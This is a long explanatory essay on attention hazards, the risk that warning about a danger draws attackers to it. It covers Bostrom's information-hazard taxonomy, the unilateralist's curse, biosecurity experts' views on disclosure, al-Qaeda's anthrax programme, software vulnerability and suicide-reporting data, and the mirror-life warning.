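# Attention hazards: when warning about a danger draws harmful attention to it

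## What an attention hazard is and how a warning can create one

An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to a dangerous idea or fact, even one that is already public. A reporter who exposes a gap in airport screening wants the authorities to close it, and a scientist who tells a parliamentary committee which kind of outbreak the country could least withstand wants the committee to act. Both may also be telling an attacker where to look. The problem comes up in counterterrorism, computer security, biology and artificial intelligence, and people in those fields disagree about when it justifies staying silent. In this debate, an "attacker" is any person, group or state that might use the information to do harm, and a "defender" is anyone who could use the warning to reduce the danger.

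The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the category in *Information Hazards* (2011), as one of many types of information hazard; his 2009 draft has the same definition. An information hazard is any risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Within that, a data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint or a genetic sequence, and an idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. An attention hazard exists where the "mere drawing of attention to some particularly potent or relevant ideas or data" raises the risk, even if people already "know" them. Bostrom's quotation marks around "know" are justified, because a fact can be in a public library without having come to the attention of someone who would misuse it.

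Parents hiding birthday presents from their children can illustrate the difference between data, idea and attention hazards. If they leave out the combination to the trunk where the presents are locked, that is a data hazard. If the children overhear that parents tend to buy presents weeks ahead and keep them in the house, that is an idea hazard, because the children now know that a search is worthwhile, even though they have no location or combination. Now suppose the children already know this, and also know about the loft and its ladder. If their father announces at breakfast that nobody is to go up to the loft this week, that is an attention hazard. He has disclosed nothing about the loft itself, but the children now know which of thirty hiding places to try first.

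An explainer from Convergence Analysis, a research group, corrects two misreadings of the broader term "information hazard". An information hazard is only a risk of harm, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can count as one even if the technology later proves safe. The harm can fall on the person who learns the information, as with film spoilers, which are on Bostrom's list, but it can also fall on others. The explainer also advises against applying the label to a whole field such as biology, because nobody has a specific reason to expect harm from most of its results.

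### How a warning shortens the search

Bostrom treats the harm as a search problem. There are countless ways to hurt people, many of which would fail or disappoint, and an attacker has the time and money to investigate only a few. If a credible person publicly warns about one of them, the attacker is more likely to investigate it, even if the warning contains no instructions, and can put the effort saved on searching into making it work. In Bostrom's example, a country that talks mostly about defending itself against viral attacks may signal to an adversary that viruses are more promising to pursue than explosives or chemicals.

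A careful warning therefore helps an attacker more than a rambling one about everything that could go wrong, which doesn't narrow down the options. When experts compare a country's weaknesses and name the worst, they do the attacker's research, and the better they do it, the more useful their conclusions are to the attacker.

That matters more if attackers are worse at the search than defenders, and there are reasons to think they often are. The security analyst Dallas Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, cites the argument that a large crowd of educated and inventive newspaper readers would be better than any terrorist at thinking up plots. In the comments on the online essay *thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a reader called Greg argues that the FBI may be far better than terrorists at finding the weaknesses terrorists could exploit, and so would be unwise to blog about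 its exercises. Both arguments rest on plausibility rather than measurement.

### Why "already public" does not settle the matter

Boyd argues that thinking of an attack is an important part of any plot, so the usual defence of a risky publication, that the information was already available, is spurious. A search engine is most useful to someone who already knows what to search for. Boyd gives a typical case of this defence from 2005, when Bruce Alberts, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended a contested article in the academy's journal by saying that a simple web search would turn up everything in it that terrorists could use.

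Bostrom argues that further discussion of a public idea can raise its salience, meaning how readily it comes to mind, which is different from whether someone could look it up. He suggests that the "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how much potential it has. An idea can be public for decades without being salient to a particular group. In a 1999 memo, an al-Qaeda leader admitted that this had been true of biological and chemical weapons.

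Attention from a reputable source also makes the idea more credible. Someone who searches the internet for ways to do harm will find plenty of nonsense and may have no safe way to test any of it. Boyd notes that a major newspaper or leading publisher lends a certain authority to what it prints.

The risk this adds varies from none to a great deal. But the fact that the information was already public only shows that an attacker could have had access to it, and the attacker may have lacked something else.

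Talking about an idea can draw attention to it, but Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress it often backfire. An adversary who notices the concealment can infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. His example is *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom describes it as a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

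Boyd has two American parallels. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Hugh DeWitt thought the article would have been forgotten if the government had said only "no comment", whereas requesting an injunction confirmed that there was something in it. In 2010 the Pentagon bought and destroyed 9,500 copies of *Operation Dark Heart*, an intelligence officer's memoir of Afghanistan. Dozens of advance copies were already in circulation, so readers could compare them with the redacted version and see exactly which passages the censors had removed. The redacted version went to the top of Amazon's bestseller list.

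*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that once a result is out, a loud argument over whether it should have been published draws more attention to it, reveals to bad actors which approaches experts think are dangerous, and rewards anyone who wants notoriety. Stories of failed suppression are a biased sample, because successful suppression goes unnoticed and nobody can count how often it works. They are a better argument against noisy suppression than against quiet restraint, since a researcher who quietly drops a line of work gives an adversary much less to notice.

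### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an attacker has 100 possible avenues, only one of which works. The attacker doesn't know which one it is and has time to examine two, so the chance of finding it is 2%. If a warning narrows the list to five, including the one that works, the chance rises to 40%. If an attacker who finds the avenue succeeds 10% of the time, the warning raises the risk of a successful attack twentyfold, from 0.2% to 4%. To bring the risk back to 0.2%, defenders would have to use the warning to cut the attacker's success rate from 10% to 0.5%, a 95% reduction that few defences achieve.

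If the attacker instead already had a 30% chance of pursuing the right avenue, perhaps because the idea is obvious, the risk before the warning was 3%. The warning still raises it to 4%, but cutting the attacker's success rate by only 25% brings it back to 3%, and any larger cut leaves the risk lower than before the warning.

In general, if *p* is the chance that the attacker pursues the avenue without the warning and *q* is the chance with it, defenders break even when they cut the attacker's success rate by a fraction 1 − *p*/*q*. If *q* is 40% and *p* is 20%, they must halve it. If *p* is also 40%, the warning has not made an attempt more likely, so any improvement in defence is a net gain. The attacker's original success rate does not affect this threshold, but it does affect how much harm is at stake. An attacker with no chance of success does no damage with or without the warning, while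 the better defences may still help against someone else.

The sketch simplifies a good deal by assuming one attacker, one good avenue of attack, and a defence that arrives in time. If the fix takes three years and the attacker needs one, the fix comes too late to help in the first attack. In a real case, nobody knows *p* or *q*, so anyone considering a warning has to guess. When many people could each give the warning alone, the one who most underrates the harm decides for everyone. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

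### What the answer turns on

Most of the dispute about warnings comes down to three quantities: counterfactual awareness, the attacker's ability to act, and what defenders gain.

Counterfactual awareness, the *p* in the calculation, is the chance that the attacker would have pursued the idea without the warning. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010), a US state homeland security official describes a standing controversy between colleagues who are sure that "we will give terrorists ideas" and colleagues who assume that terrorists have probably had the same ideas already. Each side may be right about different attackers. Lewis and colleagues argue that sharing easily discovered information does little harm when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they have it or soon will. When the likely attackers are many and unskilled, most of them might never reach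 even an easy insight on their own.

A common reason for thinking people would learn of a danger anyway is that somebody else will soon publish it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) want researchers to set this argument aside and ask which decision they would like the whole field to make, because otherwise each researcher can use the others as an excuse.

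People who learn of a danger may still be unable to exploit it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would read and understand the research, and how much money and further knowledge they would need before they could use it. The most capable attackers would have found the idea unaided and the least capable can do nothing with it, so those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", benefit most. That zone is probably narrower for a bare warning than for a full technical paper, because a warning helps only those who could do all the work themselves once they knew where to start. Who can act also depends on the subject. Lewis and colleagues observe that perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a large state, while a single person could exploit a flaw in banking software.

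A warning helps defenders more when they didn't already know about the danger, a remedy exists and the remedy is easy to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often write a software patch within weeks and send it out automatically. They contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. He knew of no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the system.

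Publicity about a danger can also draw defenders' attention to it. American power companies had long kept no spares for certain custom-built parts of the grid because the parts rarely failed. According to Shapiro and Siegel, the industry and the Department of Homeland Security began serious efforts to stockpile them only after many articles had highlighted the problem. Shapiro and Siegel model government and terrorists as racing to discover weaknesses, and they find that releasing information is often beneficial when government can draw on the rest of society better than terrorists can exploit the information.

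### Secrecy and openness

Bostrom catalogues the ways true information can do harm, but he does not argue for secrecy. He expressly declines to judge how common or serious those harms are, or how they compare with the benefits. In many cases, he writes, the best response is "no response". The benefits of information may be so large that society invests too little in it even after counting the harms, and ignorance has dangers of its own. Where some mitigation makes sense, there are options short of a ban. People can put less effort into finding and spreading certain information, and sometimes the remedy for dangerous partial information is more information.

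He is also wary of the people who would be in charge of secrecy. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth engineering professor. Kantrowitz's essay *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) argues that insiders draw status and power from their access to secrets, so it is no surprise when they see publication as a threat to national security. Kantrowitz thought that secrecy also protects what he called cherished errors, the mistakes that powerful people have reasons to keep, and that corruption spreads as officials watch others get away with it. But he acknowledged that researchers, himself included, start with a strong bias towards openness. He thought hiding the position of submarines was perfectly justified, and he accepted that a new organisation in a crisis can use secrecy well for a short time.

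*thoughts on the weapon of openness* criticizes the essay for offering few examples and fewer sources. Private companies also develop products in secret without the decay the essay predicts. In the discussion there, Greg grants that secrecy does harm but sees little sign that the harm grows, since bodies such as the US National Security Agency do not look dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. Whether the harm grows is the central question, because only a steady harm can be worth accepting for decades. Kantrowitz was also writing about military technology in a long peacetime rivalry, which is a different situation from deciding whether to publish a warning that a small group might read. His suspicion of insiders' motives applies to that decision better than his theory of technical progress does.

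Bostrom closes with two policies and does not choose between them. Under a policy of restraint, universities would give up their automatic reverence for truth-seeking, and decisions about which areas of knowledge to promote, leave alone or even impede would be more deliberate. Outsiders would take part in those decisions because scholars favour their own fields. Under a policy of openness, society would accept that true information can do harm but stay committed to free inquiry, because it has brought such benefits and attempts to curb it have been so dangerous. He adds that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising version of openness would itself be an information hazard: if people start to allow convenient exceptions to truthful inquiry and reporting, the fragile norms behind both may not survive.

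## Three views on talking about biological threats

In January 2018 a scientific journal published a team's account of rebuilding horsepox, an extinct relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. The biologist Kevin Esvelt objected in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) that press coverage had then spelled out the implications, efficiently spreading information that someone could use to cause harm. One of the biosecurity experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* argued instead that somebody had to publicise the threat, because it was getting too little attention and policies could reduce it. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall stressed in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such work was technically difficult and would remain so after publication, which limited misuse by some kinds of attacker.

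One view is that people should say as little as possible about biological threats in public, another is that they should say more, and a third is that how they say it matters most. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, published answers from 11 experts in government, foundations, universities and companies, most of whom hold parts of more than one view. Some, but not all, belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. 80,000 Hours picked people it trusted, so we can't learn much about how common each view is by counting them.

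### Restraint

Expert 11 worries especially about attention hazards, and points out that in the early 1940s the mere fact that an atomic bomb was possible was among the most closely guarded secrets. Expert 11 therefore withholds some broad categories and framings as well as specific examples, and goes public only when there is no other way to reach the people who need to know. Expert 11 thinks biosecurity needs more experts but should never become a mass movement.

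The bomb is an imperfect comparison because everybody already knows that disease can be a weapon. But the fact that some particular new thing is possible can still be secret.

In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, adapted for newcomers on a BlueDot Impact course, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) argue that defenders gain less from learning about a biological weakness than about a software flaw, because programmers can usually patch the flaw. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who moved into biosecurity, explains the difference in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023). A computer security researcher can tell the vendor about a flaw, wait perhaps 90 days and then publish everything. In biology there is no vendor, a specific fix can take years, a general one may not exist, and protecting people in the meantime could be extremely expensive.

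Kaufman thinks openness has been tremendously good for computing. But he asks readers to imagine a world that never had the early computer worms and so never developed computer security. Its cars and surgical robots run on software as unprotected as early email programs. If people there started publishing security flaws the way people do today, it would go badly, and he thinks biology is in roughly that position. He finds this sad, because people could make faster progress if they could discuss what worries them most.

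Bakerlee and Alexanian add that knowing about a specific threat often wouldn't change what defenders do. Cleaner indoor air, good protective equipment and quickly adaptable vaccines work against a wide range of threats. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, is careful about threats and open about defences. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2025, he was running the biosecurity programme of the funder Open Philanthropy, and he set out a "four pillars" plan that his team thinks could at least halve the risk from the worst biological catastrophes.

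Some defences need the details, though. Expert 5 describes the staff who check orders for synthetic DNA. The government gives them some of the sequences it thinks are dangerous but withholds others, so customers may be ordering harmful sequences that the staff don't know to look for. Expert 5 thinks this is probably the best argument against worrying about information hazards.

Lewis and colleagues describe another case, from 2013, in which researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which severely limited how many groups could work on a remedy. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original report, including its claim about the antitoxins.

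### What ten years of silence is worth

Bakerlee and Alexanian try to estimate how much early publicity could add to risk. They consider a weapon design that represents 5% of catastrophic biorisk (here, the risk of a global biological catastrophe) over the next 30 years. They assume that if nobody mentions it, somebody will rediscover it and everyone will be discussing it in exactly ten years. Publicity today would therefore lengthen the world's exposure from 20 years to 30, a 50% increase. They write that if risk rises in proportion to exposure, this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total 30-year risk.

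This is a slip. The 5% is a share of the risk, so raising it by half adds 2.5% *of the total*, which is much less than 2.5 percentage points. If the total risk is 10%, the design accounts for half a percentage point. Publicity raises that to three quarters of a point, which brings the total to 10.25%. Their figure would be right if 5% were the probability of a catastrophe from this one design. Even a quarter of a point is a lot of risk to add by publishing a blog post if the outcome is a global catastrophe.

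The example also leaves out any defensive benefit from publicity. If the publicity led governments to build broad defences that cut all biorisk by about 2.4%, that would offset the added risk. And if defenders could produce a complete remedy five years after the design became public, exposure would last five years whether the news came out now or in ten years, so silence would only delay it. Delay can still help if general defences improve in the meantime. But the 50% increase depends on no remedy ever arriving, so the example is only as strong as the claim that biological weaknesses are hard to fix.

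Bakerlee and Alexanian respond to the objection that somebody less responsible will talk anyway by saying that somebody probably will, but perhaps not for a very long time. Darwin had the idea of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, and when T. H. Huxley heard it, he thought he had been stupid not to think of it himself. An early disclosure also won't necessarily prevent a later one, and the risks from the two may add up.

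### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse gives a different reason for restraint, even when everyone involved means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each person's estimate of the value of acting contains some random error, so the more people who could act, the more likely it is that at least one of them will act when they shouldn't.

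Suppose 25 people independently discover something that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all 25 hold back is 0.95^25, or about 28%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 72%. To reduce that risk to 5%, each person's chance of error would have to fall to about 0.2%.

The arithmetic assumes independent errors, but people in one field read the same papers and talk to each other. If the 25 people form five groups whose five members always think alike, the chance falls to 23%.

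It also assumes that people act on their own impression without asking why nobody else has published. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers people who do ask. Someone who favours publishing should reason that their decision matters only if everyone else has stayed silent, in which case the others probably saw a problem. But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent, silence no longer reveals what anyone thinks, and the reasoning no longer holds. One stable outcome is for people with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time.

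Suppose 15 people have impressions that are right 75% of the time, start with no view either way, and consider the two possible mistakes equally bad. A harmful paper comes out 99% of the time if they all follow their impressions, 43% if they reason as the post describes, and 2% if they take a majority vote.

Real people seem to fall somewhere between the first two. In *It Only Takes One*, Joshua Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. (Gregory Lewis, who wrote the biotechnology paper, is a different person.) Participants usually acted alone too often, in many cases on evidence that only slightly favoured acting. But people also dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this held them back when only a few could act and they knew the stakes were high. Some biological discoveries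 meet both conditions, so 72% may be too high for those.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the objection that much historical progress came from people who ignored their peers. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of those with access presumably disapproved. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were often too deferential for other reasons. They also point out that the curse works in reverse when any one person can block the rest. If 25 colleagues each hold a veto and each has a 5% chance of wrongly using it, a useful warning has a 72% chance of being blocked.

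### Openness

Advocates of openness think this kind of blocking already happens. When Expert 3 started working in biosecurity, it was hard even to define the problem because nobody was willing to state it. Expert 3 thinks the field wrongly assumes that a few people from very similar backgrounds will solve the problem in a closed room. Those people may overestimate or underestimate the risks, while outsiders start to doubt that there is anything to worry about. Expert 3 has met many young researchers who were already uneasy about the misuse of their own work and didn't know that anyone was working on the problem.

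Expert 7 objects that a few people in biosecurity have gained a great deal of power by invoking information hazards. Expert 7 likes most of them, but where their reasoning is open to inspection, has seen them make too many mistakes to deserve that much trust. Expert 7 thinks their threat models probably contain severe errors too, which nobody outside can find. Expert 7 still keeps their secrets for the sake of cooperation, but usually finds the secrets unimpressive.

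Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, list other ways that secrecy can do harm. A laboratory may work with lax containment because nobody published the danger, and a talented graduate may conclude that nobody takes a quiet field seriously. In 1972 a student mentioned a planned genetic experiment to people outside her laboratory, and one of them raised dangers that the laboratory had not fully thought through. Secrecy also makes risks hard to compare. *Informational hazards and the cost effectiveness of open*, a forum post in favour of public discussion, argues that people overestimate the risk from asteroids and underestimate biorisk because they hear more about asteroids.

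Expert 9 argues for speaking about biological threats on political grounds. Weaknesses that need money and legislation don't usually fix themselves, and a government can't address them unless someone describes them to it. Expert 9 also thinks speaking adds little risk. An adversary capable of exploiting advances in biotechnology can already read the literature, and anyone who learns the idea from a warning will probably lack the skill to use it.

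That last argument leaves out Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", the attackers who could do the work but haven't thought of the idea. And the people who can act on a danger are often few and easy to identify, so telling them privately may bring most of the benefit with much less risk. Crawford and colleagues accept this for some ideas. Private warnings work less well for academics. Expert 2, a government employee, says academics struggle with sensitive findings and need a safe way to pass them on. Private warnings don't fully answer Expert 3 either, because whoever chooses the recipients can't know who would have had the missing idea.

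Relaxing the rules might also change less than the critics hope. Gregory Lewis, replying to Crawford and colleagues, writes that information hazards are often not the main reason for discretion. Biosecurity is an old field with powerful interests, and a clumsy newcomer can discredit a good proposal. Expert 8 gives the example of governments that avoid accusing others of running weapons programmes because they need to work with them later.

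Loud public warnings have already won political support in the United States. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, the government authorised $57 billion for biological weapons prevention and defence in about seven years, though that doesn't mean it bought the right things.

### Sober talk

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (2009), Milton Leitenberg, a long-standing analyst of biological weapons, criticises the spending of about $1 billion on vaccines and drugs against anthrax. Influenza was killing some 36,000 Americans a year, and the country was short of ordinary vaccines. Officials justified the spending with scenarios of how bad an attack could be, without evidence that any group could carry one out. Known attempts by terrorist groups were few and mostly inept, and the US count of states with weapons programmes had fallen from thirteen in 2001 to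 about six.

His main charge is that the alarm was dangerous because terrorists had learned from a steady stream of predictions why biological weapons would be so useful to them. Al-Qaeda's own account of where it got the idea supports him. He wrote that if a terrorist group ever succeeded, much of the blame would lie with American scaremongering.

Expert 5 wants to replace the exciting story about lone attackers with the true one. Someone may be inspired by hearing that one person in a garage could spend two months building a weapon that kills a billion people. Expert 5 says it would actually take two years and a great deal of money, meet obstacles throughout, and probably end in arrest. A would-be attacker who heard that would have much less reason to start.

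But if terrorists are as incompetent as Leitenberg says, inspiring them does little damage, and Expert 5 agrees that they might make no progress. The harm comes from the rare listener who is or could become capable, and that person may be hard to discourage. The FBI concluded in 2008 that a scientist who had spent 27 years at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters, and such a person would learn nothing from being told that the work is difficult.

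Sober talk is not always safe either. Describing an attempt as "slow, expensive and likely to end in prison" gives attackers nothing to work with, but a full account of why past attempts failed gives them a list of problems to solve. Leitenberg seems to accept this, since he criticises a published paper for revealing production methods and withholds the citation.

The view is hardest to defend when the danger is growing. Expert 1 recalls that in 2004 a US National Academies report recommended making all pathogen sequence data public, because the benefit to research outweighed the risk. Expert 1 thinks the risk now outweighs the benefit, at least for new pathogens that could cause a pandemic, because DNA synthesis has become cheaper. Wiblin, introducing a January 2026 interview with the policy researcher Richard Moulange, cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which AI assistance made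 PhD-level biologists meaningfully better at weapons-relevant tasks, and the effect grew with each new generation of models.

If the work is getting easier, people who have deterred attackers by describing its difficulty have no good option. Saying that it has become easier would draw attackers' attention to it, anyone who was paying attention could infer the change from silence, and repeating the old reassurance would be dishonest. Leitenberg's assessment of terrorist groups described the situation in 2009, so people can't rely on it indefinitely.

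The advice on tone holds up better. A speaker can report a growing danger without body counts or dramatic scenarios, and give equal space to the obstacles that remain and to what governments could do. Expert 9, who wants more publicity, asks for the same measured tone. Sober talk still seems a sensible way to present bad news, but the claim that attacks are too hard to be worth trying gets weaker as each obstacle is overcome.

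### Common rules and open questions

The camps agree more in practice than in their slogans. Lewis and colleagues want people to disclose information in whatever way most disadvantages attackers relative to defenders, rather than choose between openness and secrecy. That often means tiered disclosure, in which vetted defenders get the details and the public gets a general account. This can't resolve every case. Publishing research on how bird flu could become more contagious may help someone plan an attack, but withholding it makes the natural virus harder to monitor.

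Nearly everyone wants the speaker to choose an audience first. Expert 6 would give national security officials detailed facts, give the wider biosecurity community a more generic account, and perhaps not mention deliberate misuse to the general public. Expert 9 also distinguishes talking to scientists and policymakers from writing a newspaper column.

The purpose should be just as definite. Expert 10 asks whether the information is necessary to prompt action, and whether this listener has the power to act and can be discreet. If any answer is no, Expert 10 thinks hard and often consults trusted colleagues before saying anything. Wanting to look clever is a reason to keep quiet. Purpose also explains an exception Bakerlee and Alexanian make. They discourage newcomers from thinking up new ways to cause harm, but as of March 2024 they thought published tests of whether AI models could help with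 biological misuse were fairly responsible. Their reasons were that the results could lead developers to change their models and that the tests dealt with known routes to harm.

Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend that most discussions use well-known historical examples, such as the 1918 influenza or the Soviet weapons programme, or an invented virus with a stated death rate and no biological details. They say they have set their own priorities mostly from historical cases and published research. They concede that such caution is "awful" for open thinking, and that people well placed to act on specific threats have a stronger case for discussing them.

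Their other rule is to consult others before publishing. The arithmetic of the curse supports this, provided no single adviser has a veto. If five people each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a majority of them will be wrong about once in 900 cases. Bostrom and colleagues note that the dispute may be over whether to share the information at all, so asking for advice can itself leak a little of it. Bakerlee and Alexanian ask people who contact them to leave the details out of the first message.

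The camps still disagree mostly about facts that nobody has established. Restraint makes most sense if many people could carry out an attack but haven't thought of it, and if a secret usually lasts long enough for defences to improve. The case for openness is stronger if legislators won't pay for broad defences until someone shows them a specific danger, or if the insiders' models of the threat are as flawed as Expert 7 suspects, though outsiders could check those models without publishing them if the insiders gave them access. The case for sober talk depends on how difficult an attack still is. Expert 4 suspects that much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about how likely malicious people are to attempt an attack and how hard they would work at it, and admits to having no good numbers for either.

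## What past cases and data show about warnings and attackers

The best direct evidence that warnings can interest an attacker is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. It became public because Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul after the American-led invasion of 2001. The seller said they had come from Atif's office.

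### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

Al-Zawahiri was passing on what he had learned from a book about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that, despite the extreme danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying that they were simple to make from easily available materials. He thought they were as destructive as nuclear weapons and very difficult to defend against.

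René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, suggest that al-Zawahiri may have had William Cohen, then US defense secretary, in mind. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of the scene allegedly turned up later in Afghanistan. But the match isn't exact, because al-Zawahiri named nobody and referred to repeated statements. He also remembered how easy the weapons were to make, while Cohen's demonstration was about how many people they could kill.

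Leitenberg is more definite, writing that overheated American discussion "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's efforts. But George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, wrote in his memoirs that he thought al-Qaeda became interested after Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. Both accounts could be right, because Tenet was describing al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction generally. The Tokyo attack also alarmed American officials, so al-Zawahiri may have learned from the attack partly through their warnings.

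But some of al-Qaeda's interest is older than either event. Pita and Gunaratna note that the organisation already had a committee for weapons of mass destruction when it formalised its structure in the early 1990s. A defector later testified in a New York court that it had tried to buy uranium in Sudan around the end of 1993. Harmouch (2026) attributes the work to a longstanding ambition, which al-Qaeda's leaders regarded as an obligation. So al-Qaeda probably wanted such a weapon without any prompting from American officials, though their warnings may have changed which one it tried to make. That effect would fit Bostrom's picture of an attacker searching among options, and it is smaller than the one Leitenberg describes.

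Sources disagree about when the anthrax work began. Leitenberg dates it from 1997 to 2001, whereas Pita and Gunaratna say Atif and al-Zawahiri started the programme in May 1999. If it was under way before Cohen's broadcast in mid-November 1997, the broadcast can't have prompted it. If it began in May 1999, the broadcast was 18 months old by then, and al-Zawahiri had been reading Western publications on the subject only weeks before, so that reading probably contributed too.

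It is also unclear how far to trust al-Zawahiri on his own motives. He was recommending a project to a military commander, and citing the enemy's fear of a weapon would help persuade him even if the idea came from somewhere else. But he was writing privately and had nothing to gain by crediting American officials. The message is good evidence that their warnings raised his interest. It doesn't prove that he would never have thought of these weapons otherwise, and it is weak evidence of how other attackers choose.

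It also isn't evidence of ability, and al-Qaeda had very little. The programme, code-named "Yogurt", started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist named Abdur Rauf Ahmed, complained about the lack of money and failed to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree and had to abandon the laboratory in Kandahar when the invasion began in October 2001.

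A US government commission concluded in 2005 that al-Qaeda's programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies first thought. Leitenberg rejects the commission's claim that al-Qaeda had obtained a dangerous strain, and calls the work "incompetent in the extreme". On both accounts, al-Qaeda did not find these weapons easy to make, although al-Zawahiri had heard that they were.

Al-Qaeda's pursuit of a weapon it couldn't make probably took little time away from the weapons it could make, so it hardly counts in favour of the warnings. The budget was only $4,000, and in the same years al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies and prepared the attacks of 11 September 2001.

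A better reason for calm is that almost everyone heard the same warnings and very few people acted on them. American officials talked about bioterrorism more than ever after 2001, yet in 2009 Leitenberg knew of no public sign that any other international terrorist group had begun developing biological weapons. This is the closest the historical record comes to a base rate, and it suggests that attention alone seldom starts a programme. The evidence is weak, because al-Zawahiri's message became known only through the chance purchase of a computer in Kabul, and other groups may have had programmes that were never discovered.

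### Software flaws and suicide reporting

Nobody has measured how public warnings affect rare, difficult attacks, but researchers have data on two other kinds of publicity that resemble warnings in some ways.

Computer security researchers have data on attacks before and after a flaw becomes public. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that nobody had yet disclosed. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had been exploiting for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the flaw.

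This fits the distinction Lewis and colleagues draw between sophisticated and unskilled attackers. In the earlier calculation's terms, counterfactual awareness was 100% for the people already using the flaw and close to zero for the many attackers who came later. Bilge and Dumitras could only study flaws that somebody was already attacking, so their figures don't show what disclosure does when no attacker has found the flaw.

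More recently, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, examined flaws whose exploitation it first learned of in the first half of 2025. For about 32% of them, the evidence of attacks dated from the day of disclosure or earlier, up from about 24% in 2024. In most of those cases, the disclosure can't have given the first attackers the idea, and withholding it would have left defenders unaware of a flaw that attackers already knew about.

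Unlike a bare warning, a software disclosure usually identifies the exact flaw, and it often comes with a patch that attackers can study to work out what it repairs. So the increase in attacks reflects a data hazard at least as much as an attention hazard. Once one person has written a working attack, thousands of others can copy it with almost no effort, which isn't true of a weapon that needs a laboratory and a skilled team. The count also includes attacks on machines whose owners have already installed the patch, so a thousandfold rise in attacks doesn't mean that damage rose as much.

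Research on suicide comes closer to isolating the effect of attention, because a news report of a suicide tells people about something they already know is possible. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020), published in the medical journal *BMJ*, pooled the existing studies. In 14 studies, suicides were 13% higher in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's death by suicide. In 11 studies where the reports named the method, deaths by that method were 30% higher. The paper found no such increase after general reporting about suicide.

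The 30% figure is the best available measurement of the effect of salience. It suggests that publicity about a known option can change which option people choose, and that the details of a report matter. It supports the guidelines against naming the method in news reports. But the studies are observational, so they can't fully separate the effect of the reporting from the effect of the death itself, which many people would have heard about anyway.

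The 30% figure from suicide research is a poor guide to terrorism, because the number of people who could carry out a rare attack is so small and so uncertain. People at risk of suicide are numerous, many are already in a crisis, and they may identify with a celebrity they admired. The studies typically followed deaths for about four weeks, but somebody planning a biological attack would have to stay interested through years of recruiting, spending and failures. A brief rise in attention may fade long before they are ready, though it doesn't always, since al-Zawahiri was still writing about American warnings in 1999.

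### The warning about mirror life

One ambitious recent public warning concerns mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed molecules and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium, and it could infect people, animals and plants.

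Until recently, scientists regarded making a mirror cell as an attractive challenge. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million in 2019 to a project to design and build mirror cells. Some of the recipients later co-wrote *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science* that said nobody should make such organisms. The article had 38 authors in nine countries, and the J. Craig Venter Institute says the technical report published with it is 300 pages long.

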